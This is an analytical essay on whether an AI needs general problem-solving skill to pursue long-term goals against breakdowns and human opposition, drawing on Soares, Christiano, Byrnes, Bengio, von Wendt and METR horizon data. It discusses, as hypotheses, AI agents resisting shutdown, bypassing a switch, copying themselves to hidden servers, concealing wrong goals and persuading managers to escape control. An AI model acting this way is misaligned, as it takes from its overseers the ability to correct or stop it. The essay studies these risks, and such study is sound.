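# Whether an AI needs general problem-solving competence to pursue long-term goals against failures and opposition

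## The question and the terms it turns on

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, observing results as it goes. The longer the goal takes, the more likely it is that something unforeseen breaks or that somebody tries to stop the agent. According to one argument in the debate on catastrophic risk from AI, only a general-purpose system could cope with both. On this view, a general system could pursue a goal against human resistance, but a narrow one, such as a chess engine, could not. If the argument is sound, the danger lies with general systems. The argument combines claims about persistence, narrow systems and general systems, any of which could be false.

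### One factory, three systems

Suppose the owners of a factory put a computer system in charge of it, with a single instruction to keep the factory producing for a year. In March a cooling pump seizes, in June a flood closes the supply road, and in September the managers decide to cut the power.

The simplest option for the owners is a fixed controller. It reads a few sensors and follows rules an engineer wrote in advance, such as starting the standby pump if pressure in the cooling loop drops. In March this works within seconds, provided there is a standby pump. In June the controller keeps the machines turning until the raw material runs out, because it has no rule about roads. In September it stops along with everything else.

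A scheduler in its place might beat every human planner at deciding which job goes on which machine and when, but do nothing else. When the pump seizes, the scheduler takes two machines off its list and recomputes the plan around them, perhaps losing less output than the best human would. The flood appears in its data as late deliveries. The scheduler can make the stock last longer, but it cannot find out whether a barge would get through, because its variables don't include barges. They don't include managers either, and the scheduler has no representation of the power cut, so it cannot even try to solve that problem.

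A general-purpose agent with access to the factory's email, accounts and telephone has more options. It might trace the seizure to a worn bearing, find a second-hand pump, charter the barge, and come across the managers' discussion of the power cut a week before it happens. It could also misread a gauge, or forget in the seventh month what it had arranged in the second. If it does foresee the power cut, whether it tries to prevent it depends on its goals and on what its makers have trained it to leave alone.

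### Narrow and general

A narrow system is competent only in a single domain or a fixed set of situations. A general-purpose system performs a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not specifically build it for. Most real systems fall between the two.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave this idea of breadth a mathematical form. They started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence (the two collected more than 70 definitions in all, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts) and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version is a sum:

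$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, which could be a board game or a factory. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect to collect there. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

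Legg and Hutter apply the measure to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its $V$ is very high in chess but low everywhere else, and chess has little weight in the sum. Deep Blue therefore ranks below a crude learning program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, picks the most rewarding action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. On this measure, generality is a matter of degree, since an agent can gain competence in one more environment at a time. But a score summed over every computable environment guarantees nothing about performance in any particular one, and nobody would choose the table-keeping learner over the scheduler to run the factory.

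The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind Legg and Hutter's formula. No one can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm computes $K$.

Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as the ability to deal with possibilities "which cannot be wholly anticipated". If "general" has this meaning, then general systems cope with unforeseen breakdowns by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Breadth of tasks is a safer criterion because it leaves open whether a system that can draft contracts, write software and translate Portuguese can also get cooling water flowing again.

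### Horizons and disruptions

A long-horizon goal takes many dependent steps, over hours to years. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent that discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$ plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 20 steps when $\gamma = 0.95$. Five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but too few for chess, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one. A factory agent that makes one decision an hour would need a $\gamma$ of about 0.9999 to give the end of the year much weight. An agent with too short a horizon loses reward even when nothing breaks. In Legg and Hutter's example, an agent at the foot of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting, none for climbing, and a much larger one for sliding down. If it maximises only its next reward, it never climbs, and by the same logic it would never stop a pump to change a bearing.

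Researchers often measure agents built on language models differently, by their 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the same measure with a success rate of 80%.

A disruption is anything that breaks a plan under way. A failure, such as the seized pump or the flood, is a disruption that nobody intends. A countermeasure, such as the power cut, is one that people or other systems choose in order to stop or redirect the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) draws much the same distinction between a person who presses an off switch and a bolt of lightning with the same effect. Unlike the lightning strike, the person's choice depends on what the machine was about to do. A person can also try again. If the agent brings in a diesel generator,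 the managers may look for it, whereas a flood would reach it only by chance.

Recovery is getting back on course after a disruption. Anticipation is foreseeing the disruption and changing the plan before it happens. Either works for the pump, because the agent can order a replacement in March or keep one in the storeroom from January. But an agent that runs on the factory's electricity cannot recover from the power cut, however well it recovers from other breakdowns, so it must act beforehand, if only by leaving a copy of itself running somewhere else.

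Finally, persistence means reaching the same goal despite disruptions, whatever goes on inside the system. The fixed controller that starts a standby pump persisted through March without working anything out.

### Three claims

Problem-solving competence, in what follows, is the ability to find a response that works in a situation for which nobody supplied one in advance. The argument about narrow and general systems rests on three claims about it:

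1. Persistence needs problem-solving competence.
2. Narrow systems lack that competence.
3. General-purpose systems have it.

Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false, but they are usually made together. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, for instance, Soares (2023) ties success at long tasks to general skill at removing obstacles, and treats shutdown as another obstacle.

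Suppose a factory's disruptions require new solutions, and its specialised scheduler finds them. Its makers gave it a detailed model of pumps, stocks and transport, which it searches for repairs no engineer had thought of. A general-purpose agent next door forgets by autumn what it ordered in spring. In this case, persisting towards a goal requires problem-solving competence, which the specialised scheduler has and the general-purpose agent lacks.

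If the factory has two of every pump, a year's stock in the warehouse and a generator that starts by itself, production continues through March and June without anyone having to solve a problem. The engineer who doubled the pumps had to think, but the claim concerns the system that pursues the goal. Legg and Hutter point out that trying a vast number of possible solutions might also eventually produce the desired result without much intelligence. Even if the scheduler in such a factory is as incapable of solving new problems as the argument supposes, the year's output would be the same with the general-purpose agent.

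The claim about general systems can also be true on its own. Perhaps general-purpose agents are excellent at solving problems, but a good scheduler is also excellent within its own domain, and the spare pumps would have been enough anyway.

Even if all three are true, they establish only that competence is necessary for persistence, not that it is sufficient. An agent may work out exactly what to do about the power cut but lack the money, access or physical means to do it. The managers can solve problems too, so an agent facing a countermeasure also has to be better at it than they are.

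### A reason to stay switched on

Dealing with broken pumps and floods is an engineering problem. The question also matters for catastrophic risk because several writers have argued that a capable agent with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being shut down.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) begins with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot doesn't fear death, but it can't play chess while it is off, so shutdown scores very badly by its only measure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

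The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different final goals share the same useful intermediate goals, and that sufficiently intelligent agents are likely to pursue those intermediate goals. Self-preservation is useful under modest conditions. The final goal has to extend some way into the future, and the agent has to be able to advance it by continuing to exist. An order to keep a factory producing for a year meets both conditions.

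Some goals are exceptions, however. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers an agent whose primary goal is to be shut down and which does useful work only because it cannot bring about its own shutdown. Conitzer acknowledges that the idea needs more work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a less unusual exception in a robot that aims to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

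An example with invented numbers shows why the factory agent can have reason both to defer to a countermeasure and to guard against a failure. The agent serves the managers' interests, and the product may be contaminated. The agent puts a 60% chance on continued production being worth 10 to the managers and a 40% chance on its being worth −10. If it disables the switch and carries on, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch alone, and the managers know the truth and cut the power only when production does harm, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore expects to gain 4 by leaving the switch alone. If the managers are replaced by a faulty fuse that blows half the time regardless of contamination, leaving the fuse alone is worth half of 2, which is 1, while bypassing it is worth 2, so the agent does better to bypass it.

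Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot's incentive to defer to a rational human is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. The incentive shrinks as the robot grows more certain. A robot sure that its plan is good loses by deferring to anyone who might err, and one that values production for its own sake has a reason to resist being switched off, like the robot in Russell's coffee example. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis itself, along with Bostrom's 2014 inference from it that the default outcome of creating machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe.

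A system can have this reason without being able to act on it. The power cut would thwart the scheduler's goal as much as the general-purpose agent's, since without power there is no production to schedule, but this doesn't change what the scheduler does. To act on the reason, a system would need a world model (an internal representation of how its surroundings respond to events and actions) that includes the managers and the switch. It would also need some of what the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, an accurate picture of its own position and power relative to people and the world. Then it would have to find a remedy and have the means to carry it out.

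Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for this. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise such reasons, other things equal. In a talk on his own paper, published in 2009 as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro limited his argument to "sufficiently powerful" systems, which he expected to treat barriers against rewriting their own code as "problems to solve". Unplugging either Deep Blue or Omohundro's imagined chess-playing robot would end its game, but only the robot, as he imagines it, has a model of the world that includes the plug.

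### What would count as evidence

Conceptual arguments can show what a claim commits its holder to, and one good counterexample can refute a claim about what persistence always needs, but they cannot show how often a standby pump is enough. Formal results are certain given their assumptions, though someone still has to check whether a real factory, with fallible managers, meets them. Experiments measure what particular systems do when researchers disrupt them in chosen ways. For example, *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports preliminary results in which agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at r = 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair. This suggests that adaptability and success on harder tasks rise together among the agents tested, without settling whether one produces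 the other. Observation of systems in use includes disruptions that no experimenter would have thought of, but it gives less information about why a system coped or failed. Scenario studies work backwards from a catastrophe to the abilities a system would need at each step. They can show that a given route to disaster requires, say, keeping power stations running for a year without human help, but other evidence is needed to estimate how likely any system is to manage that.

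## The argument from obstacles, and the objections to it

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* comes closest to joining the three claims into one argument. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it in 2023 for people who saw that language models did not seem to want anything and asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking machines would change their minds. He replied that the models of the day were also bad at long projects, such as unprecedented feats of engineering or a series of novels full of foreshadowing, and that this was the same fact described differently. He predicted that as models got better at such projects, they would start to behave as if they wanted things.

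Soares uses "want" in a "behaviorist sense" that requires no feeling of desire. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. In an example he borrows from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

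With one step supplied from a comment Soares made elsewhere, the argument runs as follows:

1. A long-horizon goal in the real world exposes a system to surprises that keep breaking its plans.
2. Nobody can write a full plan in advance, because its decision tree is too large.
3. A system that reliably succeeds therefore needs a general skill of noticing obstacles and removing or avoiding them, while staying aimed at the same target.
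4. An attempt to shut the system down is one more obstacle.

Soares separately claims that the target need not be the one the system's makers trained it or asked it to pursue, though he admits to giving even less argument for this. If that is also true, people may discover that the target is wrong only when they try to switch the system off and it treats them as an obstacle.

Soares calls his main point vague and almost tautological, and part of it is true by definition. If any system, even a thermostat, reaches its goal with probability $p$, the chance that it meets a disruption it cannot handle is at most $1-p$. If a factory agent keeps production going all year in 95% of cases, disruptions it cannot handle can occur in at most one year in twenty. But this limit doesn't determine which disruptions those are. If managers try to cut the power in only one year in fifty, the agent can still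 succeed 95% of the time without ever having coped with a power cut. Soares's argument from reliable success to resistance to shutdown therefore works only if skill at handling common disruptions carries over to a rare and peculiar one.

### Why the plan cannot be written in advance

Soares's example for the second step is a scientist running biological experiments. A written plan that replaced the scientist would have to list every possible result of the first experiment, the right second experiment for each, and so on for later experiments. A factory that receives one yes-or-no report each day has $2^{365}$ possible histories over a year, or roughly $10^{110}$. Soares describes reasoners as "a way of compressing plans". Besides being hard to store, the plan would be hard to write, because the right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the whole situation. The planner would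 have to do this for every result that might occur, whereas a scientist does it only for the one that does.

A simple rule also compresses plans. "Start the standby pump when the pressure drops" covers a vast number of those histories because it ignores everything except the pressure. The tree is so large that a system needs some compact way of choosing its next action as reports come in, but this need not be a general reasoner. To get from the second step to the third, Soares also has to assume that disruptions vary too much to be handled by a manageable set of rules or a specialised search. He concedes that this may not hold everywhere, and that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to find a cure for cancer.

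Chess illustrates the limits of a prewritten plan. No program can list at the start of a game all the moves it will need, so it has to reassess the board after each reply. In a discussion of Soares's comment, participants asked whether a perfect instruction book could still let a beginner beat the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. The book would have to steer the game into lines where Carlsen's replies were almost forced. If each of 40 replies is 98% predictable, the chance that he makes all of them is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%. This assumes that Carlsen doesn't know about the book. If he suspects it, he can play a slightly worse move that the book doesn't cover, and the beginner then has to choose moves without its help.

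A manager who wants to stop a factory can look for situations that its emergency manual doesn't cover. Prewritten responses are therefore less reliable against countermeasures than against failures, and the case for a reasoner that works out responses as events unfold is strongest when someone is trying to stop the system.

### The overturned chessboard

Chess engines also provide an objection. An engine makes excellent long-term plans, but it does nothing if someone overturns the board, swaps two pieces or refuses to make its moves for it, because it has no representation of the room where the game is played. If the engine counts as wanting to win, then we can infer little about how a system behaves in the world from the fact that it wants something. If it doesn't, then a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything.

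Soares anticipated part of this. He grants that an engine that wins however its opponent moves shows a want-like pattern, and he thinks this differs from wanting things in the world only in degree. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, likewise count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing.

The dilemma is much weaker if persistence always means persistence against a stated set of disruptions. The engine persists against every legal move, including moves that a strong human chooses specifically to stop it, but not against someone sweeping the pieces off the table. A narrow system can therefore deal with countermeasures as long as its variables can describe them.

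But "one of degree" then covers both how well an engine handles its set of disruptions and how wide that set is. An engine that gains several hundred rating points is no closer to defending the board. Soares's conclusion requires the set to widen until it includes the people in charge, and more skill at the original task does not widen it. His best reason to expect the set to widen is the kind of task people will want done. A system that has to arrange a chess match as well as play it must deal with a double-booked hall, a lost visa and an organiser who changes his mind, so its model of the world will include people who can call off the match.

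### Who controls the want

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raises an objection that applies even if the system has general problem-solving skill. Suppose a language model is very good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" and takes account of every obstacle reported to it. If software carries out its answers, the combined system will pursue X persistently, so by Soares's definition it wants X. But the same model would be just as helpful with Y if someone asked about Y, so whoever writes the prompt controls what such a system wants.

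Arguments for catastrophic risk depend on a stronger sense of wanting, in which people can neither set the goal nor discover it by testing. Christiano thinks Soares's argument is persuasive mostly because it shifts from the weaker sense to the stronger one. He agrees that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but considers the link with long tasks overstated. In the factory, the managers could simply change the prompt to "plan an orderly closure", and the agent would work on the closure as ingeniously as it did when it chartered the barge.

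One reply accepts nearly all of this. A system that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want might be quite safe, but it still wants something, and Soares's title is about wanting, whether or not people can control it. Whether people can see and change what a system wants is then a different question. This reply defends the title, but it leaves the warning dependent on the separate claim about wrong targets.

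A more substantial reply is that a combined system can persist in pursuing a goal although no single part of it has one, so it matters where we draw the system's boundary. A calculator inside a larger machine that pursues a goal is still a tool, but the machine isn't a tool merely because it contains a calculator. In the same way, a language model may have no lasting goal of its own while the software around it stores one, passes it each new observation, prompts it for the next step and carries that step out. Bengio and colleagues say a user could turn even the deliberately non-agentic design they propose into an agent this way, whether on purpose or by accident.

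A narrower version of Christiano's point still holds, which is that the managers control the combined system as long as they can reach the place where its goal is stored. If the agent has copied itself, including its goal, to a server they don't know about, changing the original prompt won't affect the copy. The agent would make such a copy only if doing so served its existing goal and nothing else in the system ruled it out. The owners also face commercial pressure to let a system deal with more obstacles by itself, because waiting for a human to approve each step is slow, but they can decide to keep the approvals.

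A system might also complete a six-month project without any part of it looking six months ahead. Suppose a human reviewer examines each hour of an AI's work and rates how much it seems to help the project, and the AI learns only to earn good ratings. It would be like an employee who does this week's tasks for a manager who cares about the year. Critics of the comparison reply that employees do have wants, since they want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. That is true, but the risk depends on how far ahead those wants extend. An agent that cares only about the next hour's rating has little reason to prepare in January for a power cut in September, unless a reviewer would reward it for doing so. The scheme's weakness is that it may perform poorly, because what looks good to a reviewer after an hour can differ from what works after six months, and training on six-month outcomes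 takes a lot of time and resources.

Christiano also asked for a task that AI systems would be unable to do until they wanted things. He suspected that Soares would choose something like going to the moon, and would still be making the same argument after AI had made research ten times faster. One answer reused a test that Soares had proposed for another purpose, in which researchers remove all discussion of some deep insight from a model's training data and see whether the model can reach it unaided. That would measure originality, which a system might have without persistence. Another participant forecast that, by December 2025, AI would write novels good enough to win at least half of blind comparisons with a random bookshop novel, and would probably be able to do so while remaining as tool-like as GPT-4. But nobody had said how to measure "tool-like". Without a way to measure persistence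 separately from success at the task, evidence could hardly disprove the correlation in Soares's title.

### Advice without an agent

In this debate, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. If asked for a fusion power plant, a good enough oracle might supply the design, a way to get the materials and a schedule for the builders. It might also predict the side effects of a campaign to eradicate polio. People would take all the actions. An oracle in training cannot change its training data to suit any future goals, so, according to this objection, training does not encourage a habit of changing the world to achieve them.

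Soares's reply follows from the size of the decision tree. Asked for a plan in a large and unpredictable domain, an oracle can do one of four things:

- It can report that it found no plan.
- It can run out of memory or time.
- It can propose running some other reasoner as events unfold.
- It can ask for observations as they come in and recommend one action at a time, for reasons its users may not be able to follow.

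The first two results are useless. If the oracle proposes another reasoner, people have to make sure this reasoner is safe. If the oracle itself takes in observations and recommends actions, it is doing an agent's work through the people who carry them out, and calling it an oracle is falsely reassuring.

This somewhat underrates the protection that comes from having people carry out the AI's recommendations. A person who receives one recommendation at a time can refuse it, ask about something else or leave. But the protection depends on whether the person can judge the recommendation. A manager exercises control when they understand why the factory needs a barge, but very little when they approve the 200th unexplained transfer of money because the previous 199 turned out well.

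Some long projects may need less back-and-forth than Soares assumes. Keeping a factory open means responding to events, but an AI might be able to design a rocket in one pass, much as a language model answers a question. Engineers would build a prototype, discover what their specification had left out and ask again. Yudkowsky's view, as others in the debate report it, is that designing something involves trying things, watching them fail and changing course, so a machine capable of superhuman engineering would probably have the same faculties as a long-term planner. If so, an AI that only answers questions but can design a fusion plant has already dealt with obstacles in simulation, and lacks only a lasting connection to outside events. That connection is easy to add, and people have a reason to add it because they prefer a system that sends an email to one that explains how to write it.

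Bengio and colleagues propose a more careful version of the oracle, which they call Scientist AI. It would consist of a world model that generates causal explanations of data and an inference machine that uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training objective would have a single correct answer to every question, so the system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Users could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist, so that an election forecast, for example, couldn't take its own influence into account. Since a real neural network would only approximate the correct answers, much of their research plan deals with approximation errors.

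The design is based on a view of agency as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system), each of which comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues hold that loss of control, in the forms they describe, requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most of it. If they are right, a general system could solve problems very well without persistently pursuing any goal. Soares's third step would still be correct about what persistence requires, but nobody could infer from a system's competence that it will persist.

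### When shutdown is an obstacle

If an agent has a lasting goal and the general skill, and its managers order it to stop, Soares expects it to treat the order as an obstacle, much like a broken pump. The skill makes this possible, but whether it happens depends on what else the agent wants. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in his December 2024 review of Soares's essay.

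Byrnes accepts the connection between long tasks and wanting, and describes it as a duality. People worried about catastrophe are relieved that language models don't seem to be trying hard to achieve long-term goals. Investors see the same fact as a defect and pay engineers to fix it, so the engineers' success is bad news for the first group. But Byrnes points out that the essay does not prove that disaster follows, and doubts that Soares meant it to. He names three ways disaster might not follow.

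An agent may want to finish its task and also want to act with integrity and be helpful, as people often do, and the second want may be stronger when the two conflict. A factory agent of this kind would use all its ingenuity on the cooling pump in March and still stop when told to in September, without lacking any general skill. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar case formally, in which a robot gains by deferring to people because it is unsure what they value. The possibility of such an agent weakens the fourth step most, because it shows that whether a power cut is an obstacle depends on everything an agent wants, not just its assigned task.

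Makers might also shape what the agent wants so that turning against them never looks attractive to it, even in situations unlike those in its training. Byrnes considers supervising an AI's process, as the hourly ratings would do, sound in principle but doubts that it will work in practice. Finally, people could keep humans in the loop instead of building systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. This option does not rebut Soares's argument, and Soares recommends it, at least until somebody knows how to give such systems the right targets. Byrnes notes the economic pressure against it.

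Human goals are also less uniform than the fourth step assumes. People defend some goals for life, such as getting enough to eat, but take up and drop others. Someone might open a business selling apple pies because it pays, and willingly close it when it no longer does. The usual answer is that selling pies was only a means, and that the owner still has, and defends, the goal of getting money or status. How strongly the factory agent defends production therefore depends a lot on whether its makers gave it production as a final goal or as something worth doing for as long as the managers ask for it.

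Soares makes a separate claim about whether makers can choose between the two, using human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. For a long time these wants led to descendants, but the invention of birth control made it clear that descendants had never been what people wanted. Soares thinks a trained AI will similarly end up pursuing a mix of things that were correlated with success in training.

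A critic of the analogy with evolution observed that the mismatch between human goals and what evolution selected for was visible very early to anybody who looked closely. The Kahun papyrus, an Egyptian medical text from around 1850 BCE, contains recipes for contraception. If wrong goals in AI systems show up while the systems are still weak, people have time to correct them. But the goals would have to show in the systems' behaviour, and an agent that understood its situation could have a reason to hide them. The example of evolution shows that training can produce a goal that differs from the one it selected for, but it doesn't show how large or dangerous the difference will be in an AI.

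The argument remains in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. His picture of safe development relies on controlling AI systems' options as well as their motivations. An agent with slightly wrong goals is less dangerous than the one Soares describes if it has few ways to act on them. How tightly its options must be limited depends on what it would need to escape human control.

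### How much skill it takes to escape

Bengio and colleagues hold that narrow systems, such as programs that predict protein structures, play chess or detect cancer in medical images, are unlikely to have the knowledge they would need to escape. Such programs can outperform both people and powerful general systems at their one task, but they learn nothing from it about guards, passwords or electricity bills. Leading developers nevertheless build general systems, because learning systems benefit from exposure to many subjects. Knowledge of one domain helps with reasoning in another, and the combination can produce skills that nobody trained the system to have. This breadth makes a system useful, but it may also make the system able to carry out a dangerous plan.

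Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that a general but non-agentic AI generate artificial training data in one carefully chosen domain, and that developers train a narrow AI on it. The domain would exclude fields that could help the narrow AI escape, such as persuasion and hacking. The narrow AI might be superhuman in its own field, and developers could have strong assurances that it was unable to escape control by itself. They could also restrict its actions to its domain, so that a system for driving cars could only drive. Bengio and colleagues caution that narrow agents with complementary skills might collude, and that a narrow agent might find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

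The proposal's case for narrow systems depends on which skills they lack, not just on how few they have. A system expert only in persuasion and hacking would be narrow, but under the proposal, developers should avoid exactly that kind of system.

Karl von Wendt argued in 2022 that an AI could win a conflict with people without surpassing them in every field. He calls an AI uncontrollable if it can get around nearly all human attempts to correct its decisions or limit its influence. He treats a conflict between an AI and people as a game in which they want the world in different states, and the AI wins if it gets the state it wants. To win, it needs only enough skill and knowledge to beat its opponents in that situation. Fast decisions, a good memory and access to large amounts of data would help it, and the ability to manipulate people might help most. The ability to move around, handle tools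 and understand physical processes may matter much less.

Von Wendt's examples support him only in part. He cites AI systems' victories over the best humans in one game after another, but those games had fixed rules that neither side could break, and he acknowledges that a contest for control is far more complex. He also points to companies that resist environmental regulation by lobbying, supporting friendly parties or moving their factories abroad. These are real contests over control, and regulators do lose them. But companies consist of people, who are among the most general problem-solvers known, so their victories are weak evidence of what a system with a few skills could do.

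The AI also needs more abilities than "enough skill" suggests. It has to model the real world, compare the present state with the one it wants, plan, act through machines or people, measure the results and revise the plan. It must also recognise itself as part of the plan, which is what von Wendt means by Carlsmith's term "strategic awareness". All this requires much less than human-level ability at everything, but far more general ability than a chess engine has. Bengio's protein predictor is much less general than von Wendt's winning system, so Bengio and von Wendt could both be right about their own examples.

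Bengio and colleagues are right about narrow systems in general only if two conditions hold. First, escape must require knowledge that specialised training does not supply by accident. This is plausible for a system trained on proteins, but less so for a factory scheduler whose owners later let it negotiate with suppliers, since negotiation is a form of persuasion and invoices can give access to other firms' accounts. Second, the system must be unable to get the missing skills from another AI, an improved copy of itself, a helpful person or any other source.

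Von Wendt's position requires a situation where a few skills are enough and the opponents cannot withdraw. The overturned chessboard gives reason to doubt that opponents would be confined in this way. Managers who are losing an argument by email can stop reading their email and cut the power at the fuse box. A system with a few skills wins only if it acts before they do this, or if it can manipulate them into not wanting to. It must also have acquired strategic awareness along with those skills. Whether a system can persist widely without a detailed world model is a matter for theorems as much as for examples.

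The two positions on physical skills are closer than they look, because both rely heavily on persuasion. Bengio and colleagues note that, until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, a rogue AI would need humans for physical work and would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware. They think superhuman persuasion could make up for this, particularly where power is concentrated and an AI would have to influence only a few leaders. Von Wendt's remark that physical skills may prove less important is most convincing for a short contest, such as one over whether the power stays on this afternoon. A goal that takes years also requires someone to replace worn machine parts, so RAND's list of requirements for a catastrophe is relevant to it. An AI that has persuaded managers to keep a factory open can leave the repairs, and much of the problem-solving, to their mechanics, but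 one that has driven everyone out has to find another way to get the repairs done.

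## What mathematics says about persisting through disruption

### Errors that multiply

A factory agent that must handle its own repairs for a year makes thousands of decisions, and even a small chance of error in each adds up. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the project, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps.

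Now suppose the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes before they do lasting harm. Its chance becomes

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

which is about 90% if it repairs nine mistakes in ten. Repair at that rate does as much good as cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. It lets the agent attempt about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

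Lasting a year is much harder. At one decision an hour, the agent makes 8,760 decisions and, at the same error rate, about 88 mistakes. To have a 90% chance of getting through the year, it can leave only about one mistake in 830 unrepaired.

Both formulas assume that mistakes are independent and that every unrepaired one is fatal. Real factories survive many mistakes, since an hour of bad scheduling may lose only an hour's output. But real mistakes also occur together, as when the same flood closes the road and soaks the generator.

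The formula is the same whether a standby pump, a line in a manual or a resourceful agent makes the repair. But a long horizon favours the resourceful agent. If a manual covers nine mistakes in ten, the factory still has about nine mistakes a year that the manual doesn't cover, and the chance of getting through the year is about 1 in 6,400. So the claim that persistence needs problem-solving competence becomes more plausible as the horizon lengthens, as long as new kinds of mistake keep appearing. If the same dozen kinds recur, somebody can add them to the manual.

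### Half-lives

Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), applied similar reasoning to data on real agents. His model gives each agent a constant hazard rate, or the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

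The model also links the horizons for different success rates. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. Ord took the model's rough fit to the data as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success fell more slowly than the model predicts. People completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would imply about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20% of tasks that long. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, though he noted that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

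Measured ratios have been lower than predicted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study by the research organisation METR that supplied Ord's data, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR later estimated an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, a ratio of at most 0.19. With a constant hazard, the same 80% horizon would imply a 50% horizon of about 9 hours 40 minutes. METR warns that its tasks do not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the exact ratio is unknown.

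In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, where $\lambda$ sets the timescale. If $k=1$ the hazard is constant, and if $k<1$ it falls as the task goes on. Estimates of $k$ were mostly around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for humans. A $k$ of 0.6 would make the 80% horizon about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, and the figures for Mythos Preview imply a $k$ of at most about 0.69.

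The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, but a Weibull curve with $k=0.6$ gives about 50 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord reports that its 99% horizons are 20 times longer, though he considers these horizons "deeply uncertain".

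Differences between tasks can make an agent's hazard appear to fall over time, even if surviving the early steps of a task doesn't make the agent any less likely to fail later. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half its tasks and one hour on the rest, with a constant hazard within each task. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks. If the same constant hazard applied to every task, that rate would drop to under 4% at ten hours, but the true average is 25% because the agent still completes half of the easier tasks.

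Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) works out its consequences. If METR's type of curve is correct, any ratio below a quarter, such as that of Mythos Preview, is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Running the same task repeatedly gives more information. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. If the hazard falls within a task, the two successes are harder, and if it rises, they are easier.

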